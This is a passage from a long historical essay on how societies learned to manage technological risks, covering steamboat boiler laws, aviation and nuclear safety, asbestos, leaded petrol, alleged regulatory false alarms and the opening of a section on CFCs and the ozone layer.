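Between the first period and the last, the death rate fell by 87 per cent and traffic grew 6.9-fold, so the number of deaths hardly changed. In between, deaths almost doubled by 1847–51 even though the risk per mile had halved. Steamboat owners complained to Congress in 1840 that it was regulating them while their boats were becoming safer. They were right that the death rate was falling, but the public was reading about the deaths. American roads followed the same course a century later. Steamboat explosions also became deadlier, killing an average of about ten people each in the mid-1830s and sixteen in the late 1850s, probably because boats had become larger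 and more crowded.

To separate the effect of the laws from the trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

log(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × fleet age + d × crowding + e × law

Fleet age and crowding enter as logarithms. The last variable is 0 before the law took effect and 1 afterwards, so *e* measures any sudden drop beyond what the other variables predict. They found no detectable effect for the Act of 1838, but estimated *e* at −1.049 for the Act of 1852. Since exp(−1.049) is about 0.35, this means about 65 per cent fewer explosions per person-mile than there would otherwise have been. The equivalent estimate for deaths, −1.755, implies a fall of about 83 per cent.

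This result is less certain because quite a lot else changed around 1852. Glass water gauges became practical, wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers, and owners adopted the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boilers while the boat stood at the dock. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of Burke's report, which carried long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. A variable that switches on in 1853 could pick up some of the effects of these changes. When Langlois and colleagues switched it on in 1848 or 1850 instead, it showed no significant effect, and in 1854 or 1856 it showed a weaker one. They also tested whether a single equation could fit the years before and after the law. Recomputing that test from their published residuals gives an F statistic of about 3.9, above the critical value of 2.71, so something did change. Their draft has flaws, including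 traffic figures for 1830 that are identical to those for 1828, but these are unlikely to account for the break.

Langlois and colleagues also projected the pre-1852 relationship forward. Their projected rates imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, whereas about 47 occurred. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it by 1860. One reading is that the law made careless owners do in 1853 what they would have done anyway by the late 1860s, which would still have saved several hundred lives.

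The trend came mostly from ordinary engineering. By the end of the 1830s, western boats had settled on one basic engine and boiler design, which mechanics could improve gradually. Langlois and colleagues suggest that ownership also mattered. The proportion of boats with five or more owners fell from 24 per cent in 1830 to 14 per cent in 1860, and an owner with a larger share has more reason to train and watch the crew.

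### Britain leaves land boilers alone

Britain regulated boilers on trains and passenger steamships but not the far more numerous ones in factories. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* found that recorded deaths from land boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording and wider use of steam explain some of the rise, but deaths seem to have grown faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. Some workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. A factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

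Britain was also bad at learning from boiler explosions. Until the 1880s, only a coroner's inquest could officially investigate one, and only if somebody had died. Few jurors or witnesses understood boilers, and juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Some coroners wanted to call engineers, but the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that explosions were the other's responsibility.

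Manufacturers organized their own inspections. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon offered inspections too. Privately inspected boilers had good safety records, but by 1870 they made up fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers, and their owners tended to be the careful ones. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could refuse to insure it but could not shut it down. In 1871 a parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that steam users would then feel less responsible for safety. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for official inquiries after an explosion.

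Deaths had already begun to fall by then, from about 70 a year in the 1860s to about 30 a year in 1882–85, even though boiler use grew. Bartrip cannot say exactly why, but he lists possible reasons, including better riveting, the switch from wrought iron to mild steel, private inspection, better-educated workers, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries.

The British record supports Langlois and colleagues' view that engineers can make a technology much safer without state inspectors, but it also shows that this can take a long time. The risk in British factories appears to have risen for about thirty years before it fell, whereas the risk per mile on the rivers was falling from the start. The two cases differ in too many ways to show what inspection would have achieved in Britain, though leaving four-fifths of boilers uninspected is unlikely to have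 saved any lives.

### How aviation learned from near misses

Early aviation safety worked much like the Franklin Institute's programme, with investigators trying to find out why an aircraft had crashed. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at a crack that had grown from repeated stress. This was metal fatigue, which had puzzled the French experts after the Versailles railway disaster of 1842. Designers then learned to build structures that could survive a crack long enough for someone to find it.

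Over the following decades aviation moved towards embedded precaution, which means building safety into equipment, routines and organisations so that it does not depend on predicting each failure. Independent investigation was one part of this. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 investigated accidents to boats they had certified themselves, so an honest finding might embarrass them. In the 1970s Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, from the department that contains the aviation regulator. International rules also state that investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

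In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn anyone else's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA because pilots would not confess mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The Act of 1852 had required engineers to report accidents under threat of losing their licences, whereas the later system rewards people for reporting. It also collects events in which nobody died, which are far more common than crashes.

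Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Suppose that a component fails on one flight in a thousand. If an aircraft has two, and they fail independently, both will fail on one flight in a million. But suppose that 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as contaminated fuel or a flaw in shared software. The chance of losing both is then about

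(0.99 × 0.001)² + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or eleven in a million. Even a small share of common causes makes the pair eleven times less reliable than the simple calculation suggests, so engineers put much of their effort into keeping backups separate.

Commercial flying has become much safer. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated that worldwide one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. The number of deaths still varies widely from year to year. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people, more than died aboard all airline flights in 2024.

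Barnett and Reig Torra's figures imply that the risk of air travel fell by about 7 per cent a year. Steamboat deaths per person-mile on the western rivers fell by about 8 per cent a year between the mid-1830s and the late 1850s. The units differ, and it is presumably harder to reduce a risk that is already low, as the airlines did. Still, it is not obvious that modern institutions learn from accidents any faster than steamboat mechanics and inspectors did.

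The learning is not permanent either. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. A faulty reading led to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018. The US regulator then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that knowledge of a complex system improves while the design stays stable and becomes less reliable after a significant innovation. The 737 was one of the most familiar aircraft in the world, which may have made it easier to underestimate what had changed.

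### Nuclear power

Even one nuclear disaster was too many, so engineers could not rely mainly on disasters to learn how to make reactors safe. From the beginning they added backup cooling, several barriers around the fuel and, in most countries, a strong containment building, but they were slower to learn from one another.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The plant was running at low power, and they found the error in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A lamp there showed only that the valve had received the signal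 to close. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

Within a year the American industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of incidents. Companies had a strong motive to cooperate, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Companies also rewrote their emergency instructions. Operators had been expected to work out which accident was happening and then follow the procedure for it. The new instructions, a clear example of embedded precaution, tell them how to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, whatever the cause.

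Commercial nuclear power has had two worse accidents since. The death tolls, as Parson gives them, are lower than many people suppose:

- **Three Mile Island (1979):** no deaths, and none projected from radiation.
- **Chernobyl (1986):** about 35 deaths from injuries and acute radiation, and about 4,000 projected from cancer.
- **Fukushima (2011):** approximately no deaths projected from radiation, but about fifty among ill and elderly people during the evacuation.

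Two of these figures look low. The World Health Organization's 2006 projection for Chernobyl was about 9,000 cancer deaths, including people in less contaminated areas, and estimates for all of Europe are higher. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, including stress, displacement and interrupted medical care. Most of these people might have lived if the authorities had managed the evacuation better, or in some places not ordered it.

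Parson compares Chernobyl with coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. He estimates that if Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators replaced every American coal plant, the country could have up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. On his own figures for 2010, three would kill about 12,100 people, so the saving would be closer to one thousand. With the higher projection of 9,000 deaths per accident, one a year would still kill fewer people than coal, but two would kill more.

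He also concedes that some controls at nuclear plants may be excessive because they are very expensive or do little. The good record covers only the operation of reactors. Many countries have no permanent store for their most radioactive waste, and someone could still divert nuclear material to weapons.

### Charles Perrow's "normal accidents"

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that precautions of this kind could never be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that two features together make serious accidents inevitable. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. A nuclear reactor has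 both features. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department seldom spreads quickly to the others, while an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand.

Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. The misleading lamp at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX software, which Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling, are good examples. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power.

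Chernobyl happened two years after the book, and Fukushima 25 years after that. Counting Three Mile Island, commercial reactors have had three severe accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 6,700. At that rate, today's fleet of a little over 400 reactors would have one about every sixteen years. Perrow was right that such accidents would continue, but he gave no rate, and his theory fits almost any record that is not perfect. It also does little to help decide whether a technology is worth having, because that depends on how often it fails and how many people each failure kills. Aircraft are complex and tightly coupled too, and Perrow accepted that aviation could keep improving.

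A more specific problem with using his theory to explain the three nuclear accidents is that someone had already seen the danger in each case. An earlier incident at Davis-Besse had revealed the danger before Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor briefly increased its power, an effect Soviet engineers had observed in 1983 at a plant of the same type in Lithuania. At Fukushima, redundancy did not protect the emergency generators because the tsunami flooded nearly all of them. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, but had not strengthened its defences. These accidents seem to have resulted more from institutional ignorance or inaction than from interactions that nobody could foresee. That is discouraging, but organisations can do something about it, as the airlines did after 1974.

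### What this kind of learning needs

Steamboats, aircraft and reactors became safer partly because people could learn from their failures. Such learning requires frequent failures, or at least frequent near misses. If a system has run *n* times without a failure, its operators can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failure per run is below about 3/*n*. Showing from experience alone that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash would take about three million flights without one, and the world's airlines make that many in a month. Showing that reactors suffer severe accidents less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without one, or more than seventy years for the present fleet. The nuclear industry therefore depends heavily on studying stuck valves and other small faults, which can work only if those faults resemble the start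 of a large accident.

Learning from accidents also requires that society survive them, even if the people involved do not. Many passengers died on the *Moselle*, but thousands of other people were still alive to demand a better law, which came fourteen years later. Even after Chernobyl, there were engineers who could modify the remaining reactors of the same design. Nothing in the record of boilers or aircraft rules out the kind of accident Eugène Huzar feared, one that would leave nobody to learn from it.

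Finally, people must be able to trace the harm to its cause. A burst boiler killed its victims within hours or days, and an inspector could examine the torn plates. The later deaths from Chernobyl are harder to trace. Scientists estimate them by multiplying radiation doses by a risk per unit of dose, and no doctor can tell most of these cancers from the far larger number that would have occurred anyway. People knew to look for them because a reactor had visibly burned for days. If the same dose had leaked quietly over thirty years, people might have taken much longer to suspect the plant.

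## Why early warnings were ignored, and how often warnings were wrong

People breathed in small amounts of asbestos and lead from petrol every day, and those who fell ill often did so decades later, when the cause was hard to identify. Experts warned about asbestos within twenty years of the start of large-scale mining, and about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but governments took more than half a century to bring either under control. Supporters of precaution regard such delays as typical. Critics reply that regulators have also acted on many warnings that were wrong, and that people forget these.

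### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were using it in more than a hundred products. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles.

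In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in an asbestos factory for fourteen years. The man said that the nine others working in his room when he joined had all died at about thirty, but nobody checked his account. The same year, a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women who spun and wove asbestos. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

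The British government finally commissioned a proper survey of asbestos workers in the late 1920s. Investigators examined 363 of them and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of the group and in two-thirds of those with at least twenty years in the job. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed insulation, whose work was riskier. By 1968 inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under the rules.

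By then scientists had found that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that a few months' exposure can cause. Britain tightened its rules in 1969, but the new dust limit took no account of cancer. The limit was weak even for asbestosis. The researcher Julian Peto later told an official inquiry that one worker in ten would get the disease at that level. Britain banned asbestos completely in 1999.

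Gee and Greenberg cite estimates of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in the European Union over the following 35 years. Much of this harm was still avoidable after mesothelioma was discovered. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases of disease.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked General Motors about the risk. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question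 very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

In October 1924 workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within a week. Others had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. Needleman and Gee count at least eleven deaths at the three sites, while Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts at least nineteen. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

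The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, and the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive, suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban but warned that longer exposure or wider use might prove harmful, and urged the government to keep studying the question, which the Public Health Service never did. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, remarks that lead took sixty years to remove from petrol, compared with two years to introduce.

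The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and the courts upheld the order in 1976. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000, a fall of 85 per cent. Researchers have since found damage to children's intelligence at about 5 micrograms. Needleman and Gee estimate that the fall in blood lead raised average IQ by five or six points. The 2002 study behind their economic figures estimated 2.2 to 4.7 points, which would still be a large gain across a whole population.

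Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002 leaded petrol was still on sale in 117 countries, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign, and the blood measurements are firmer evidence than its estimate.

The two control lags have different shapes:

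| | Asbestos (Britain) | Leaded petrol (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1898 | 1922 |
| First binding national rule | 1931 | 1973 |
| Effective control | about 1980 to 1999 | late 1970s |
| Years from warning to rule | 33 | 51 |
| Years from rule to control | about 50 to 68 | about 5 |

The asbestos figure is a range because "effective control" is hard to define. European imports fell after 1980 and Britain banned asbestos in 1999, but British deaths were still rising when Gee and Greenberg wrote, because people were dying from dust they had breathed decades before. Under a strict definition, effective control came later than the ban.

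Americans waited longer for a rule on leaded petrol than the British did for one on asbestos, but the American rule worked almost at once. Only a few companies made the lead additive, so the government could control it at the source, and lead levels in blood fall fairly soon after exposure falls. Asbestos was harder to control because it was in thousands of workplaces and buildings, and British inspectors hardly enforced the rules they had.

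### Diseases that take decades

Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40. A study of today's patients therefore measures the effect of working conditions a generation ago. Murray told the 1906 inquiry that factories had since become less dusty, so disease was less likely. Defenders of asbestos could say the same in every later decade, and nobody could refute them for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

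The delay also makes a growing problem look small. Suppose use of a material grows by 5 per cent a year, exposure per unit of use stays the same, and the disease it causes takes forty years to develop. Since 1.05⁴⁰ is about 7, the people exposed this year will eventually suffer about seven times as many deaths as doctors are seeing now.

Survivors were misleading too. Deane pointed out in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only mortality statistics could settle the matter. In 1952 the doctor of the asbestos company Turner Brothers was still reassured to hear of vigorous men over seventy in the Canadian mines. Smoking made the statistics harder to interpret. In one American study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, but the two together multiplied it by more than fifty. A company could blame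 the cigarettes, even though most of the asbestos workers who smoked and got lung cancer would not have got it without the asbestos.

Reviewing a history of the British asbestos industry, the economist John Kay concluded that the tragedy "was not, fundamentally, anyone's fault", although he thought secrecy had made it worse. He has a point about mesothelioma, which nobody could have predicted in 1898. But Britain had known since 1930 that most long-serving workers were getting asbestosis. Controlling the dust for that reason would also have prevented many of the cancers, including those nobody yet expected.

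### Who had to prove what

At the 1925 conference, industry speakers said that leaded petrol was essential to American progress and that nobody had shown any danger to the public. Several doctors answered that the companies should have to show it was safe. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, saw no way to regulate the fuel. A factory could control its own conditions, she said, but "how can you control the whole country?" Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

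The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, as it was in 1926. The committee reviewing leaded petrol had found some stored lead in the men it examined but no clear cases of poisoning, and it considered its own study too small and too short. A committee that required the companies to prove safety would have kept leaded petrol off the market on the same findings, but this one asked whether there were grounds to prohibit it, and let sales resume.

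British governments did much the same sixty years later, in the 1980s, when they asked a Medical Research Council panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. Needleman and Gee note that the panel would have given a rather different answer if asked for the lowest dose that had any adverse effect.

The doctors' standard could also be unreasonable. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed. But he wanted "absolute proof" that the public was in no danger, a standard no product could meet and much like Eugène Huzar's demand for proof of perfect harmlessness. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, made the more practical proposal to continue with leaded petrol only after long and careful study.

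Courts eventually shifted some of the burden of proof away from regulators. In a 1976 case on leaded petrol, a US appeal court held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal body upheld France's asbestos ban against a Canadian complaint, ruling that a government may base health policy on the opinion of a minority of qualified scientists.

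### Research paid for by the producers

For about forty years after 1926, the lead industry paid for nearly all American research on leaded petrol. General Motors had already paid for one of the earliest studies, in which the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust fumes. The contract let the Ethyl Corporation comment on and approve drafts, and the Bureau agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. The Bureau reported that the danger to the public was remote. Critics pointed out that it had used too few animals for too short a time and kept the cages well ventilated.

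The medical committee of 1925 also relied on the company's data. An Ethyl laboratory test suggested that about 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. From this, a committee member tentatively estimated that traffic would add 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. When the Public Health Service measured the air in three American cities in 1961, it found at least 1.4 micrograms, seventy times the estimate. Traffic had grown about sixfold by then, which explains only part of the difference.

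The most influential researcher, Robert Kehoe, ran a laboratory founded by the industry and was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead in the body was natural and, below a certain level, harmless. When critics said that everyone in the plant was exposed, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too.

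Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had dated the age of the Earth, found the flaw in this reasoning. Lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples, and he traced it to industry. In 1965 he argued that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, so the levels Kehoe had taken for natural were only typical of modern people. Kehoe, asked to review the paper, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

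Kehoe may well have believed what he said. A company can create doubt without asking anyone to lie if it pays for all the research and the researcher asks a convenient question. Some companies went further. Turner Brothers asked Doll for his study, and its directors then tried to stop him publishing it. When the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, the industry claimed in a *New York Times* advertisement that the figure was a million. The US government also helped the industry in 1936, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

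Needleman was personally involved in this fight, since the lead industry attacked him over his research on children, and Kovarik is openly hostile to the companies. But both accounts draw on the companies' own letters, contracts and internal histories, which are hard to dismiss.

### Money already invested

In October 1921 Midgley drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, and told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages". By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to stop knocking. In the meantime, his employer had invested in making the additive, which Midgley calculated in 1923 could earn about $36 million a year.

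His later statement was false, because about two dozen other industrial countries were using alcohol blends. The alternatives may still have been less commercially attractive. A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, while alcohol had to replace 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel, and Midgley thought that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. The Ford Motor Company reported a price of 10 to 20 cents, presumably for alcohol from other sources. The 1925 conference did not discuss alternatives, so it is unclear whether drivers would have paid much more.

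Old investments still influenced the companies' decisions half a century later. Needleman recalled asking a DuPont representative, after a good deal of wine, why such a capable company had not invented a safer additive. The man said its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so spending $100 million on research would not pay. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins them, so the company now wanted it removed from petrol. Evidence that lead harmed health had been accumulating for years, but it was much easier to act on once the country's largest carmaker had the same aim.

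The asbestos companies could also leave others to pay for the illness asbestos caused. Turner Brothers' annual profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, when it was giving some widows £1 a week. Mineral wool had replaced asbestos in many American oil refineries by the 1950s, but the spread of substitutes was slowed by agreements among the asbestos companies and by the low price of asbestos, which didn't include the cost of the illness.

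### The "Late lessons" reports and some quicker decisions

The histories of ignored warnings and of mistaken ones both come largely from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor. The 2001 volume covers fourteen cases, including benzene, PCBs, overfishing and mad cow disease, as listed in Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The second volume adds twenty more, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*.

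The agency did not choose these cases at random, and it describes the project as an illustration of how damaging the neglect of precaution can be. Hansen and Tickner say that every case in the 2001 volume was a false negative. That is slightly too strong, because one case concerns growth hormones in cattle, which the European Community banned in the 1980s. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but say they received no suitable ones. The collection is good evidence of how delays happen, but it cannot show how often, since nobody has a list of all the warnings that experts gave over the same period.

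West Germany acted faster than Britain on lead in petrol, though both received scientific advice about it around 1971. Germany limited lead to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, with no significant cost to its economy. Britain planned to reach 0.4 by 1976 but postponed that limit, and did not decide on 0.15 until 1981. The policy scholar Nigel Haigh suggests that Britain may have been slower because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives.

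The US government acted quickly on nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978, soon after the concern became public, it required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the compounds. Many European countries banned lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, mainly to protect painters, while the United States allowed it indoors until 1971. In the German case and the American nitrite case, a cheap remedy was already available, which seems to have mattered at least as much as the strength of the warning.

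### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite error, regulations that had turned out to be unnecessary. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and articles. They checked each against reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national ones, and used journal articles where there were no reviews.

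Only four of the 88 met their definition, which requires both regulation and strong later evidence that the risk was not real:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
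| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include global warming, ozone depletion, PCBs and radon in houses, and calling these false alarms was a serious mistake. The definition covers only regulatory mistakes, so it leaves out public scares such as the one over the MMR vaccine. Parents in Britain refused this safe vaccine because of a worthless study of twelve children, but health agencies continued to recommend it.

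The four accepted cases have little in common:

- **Swine flu.** In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because it seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came.
- **Saccharin.** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism probably does not operate in humans.
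- **Food irradiation.** The US government withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after worrying animal studies, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. International reviews have found irradiated food safe to eat.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** After the disease ruined crops in 1970, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

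Only saccharin and irradiation are cases of excessive caution about a technology. The swine flu programme is closer to the reverse, since the government used a vaccine on a very large scale to guard against a natural threat. The corn decision did not restrict anything.

Acting on a warning that turns out to be false can still be sensible. The swine flu programme cost about $225 million, including lawsuits. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar financial loss, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 225/3,900, or about 6 per cent. Officials had reason to think it was higher, because in their experience every new strain had led to a major epidemic. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which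 would have avoided the nerve disease, but the committee hardly discussed the idea.

### How the standard of proof affects the count

Cox, a risk analyst, said that the analysis behind the 88 cases had treated weak statistical associations as proof of cause and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured facts. In one case it counted the assumption that children eat contaminated soil as evidence of danger from dioxin. He argued that such criteria could label a risk real even if it did not exist, which might explain why the analysis found so few false alarms.

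Some of the verdicts do look strange. Monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, is listed as a real risk, although food agencies consider it safe in ordinary amounts. Mad cow disease is listed as undecided, long after scientists had accepted that it caused a fatal brain disease in people. So the mistakes do not all favour precaution. Cox's objection also does not affect cases such as PCBs or second-hand smoke, where the evidence of harm is overwhelming.

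The larger problem is that the share of false alarms depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. The four known false alarms make up less than 5 per cent of all 88 cases, but 12.5 per cent of the 32 that Hansen and Tickner did settle as either real risks or false alarms. If every undecided risk had been regulated and later proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent of the list, though that is very unlikely.

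Many of these cases may never be resolved. Suppose that 1 per cent of people get a certain cancer anyway and a chemical raises this to 1.1 per cent. A study would need about 160,000 exposed people, and as many unexposed, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Because almost no harmless chemical can meet that standard, few false alarms will be confirmed, however many there are.

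Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, concluded from the same cases that false alarms are no reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. This does not follow. A regulator weighing costs should act when

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of acting

If the harm would cost ten times as much as the precaution, it is worth acting on any risk with more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. Nine out of ten risks that only just pass this test will be false alarms. Regulators who rarely raise false alarms have probably been waiting for much stronger evidence, and Hansen and Tickner say that agencies have concentrated on avoiding false alarms and have missed more real risks as a result. More cautious agencies would raise more false alarms, perhaps many more, but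 many of those would still be reasonable decisions.

Supporters of precaution are therefore right that critics have exaggerated past over-regulation, at least in the examples they chose to publicise. But nobody knows the rate of false alarms, and, as the critics say, it would be higher under a stricter policy. The record better supports Hansen and Tickner's narrower claim that mistaken regulation is often easier to undo than the harm from failing to regulate. It was clear by the spring of 1977 that the swine flu epidemic was not coming. Removing the saccharin label took until 2000, but people could buy the sweetener throughout. Leaded petrol is gone, but much of its lead is still in the soil of the cities where people burned it.

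## From a scientific prediction to a treaty: CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who put lead in petrol, also invented the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. In the 1920s most household refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, two can burn, and leaks had killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues made a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that guinea pigs could breathe unharmed. He demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont sold it as Freon, the first widely used chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC.

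The tests were sound, and refrigerators did become safer. But Midgley tested only for toxicity and flammability, the dangers people already associated with refrigerants. He could hardly have tested for ozone loss, because the British scientist Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer only in 1930. A professor had warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but nobody could have given a similar warning about CFCs. The stability that made them safe in a kitchen also made them a threat to the ozone layer.

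### How CFCs destroy ozone

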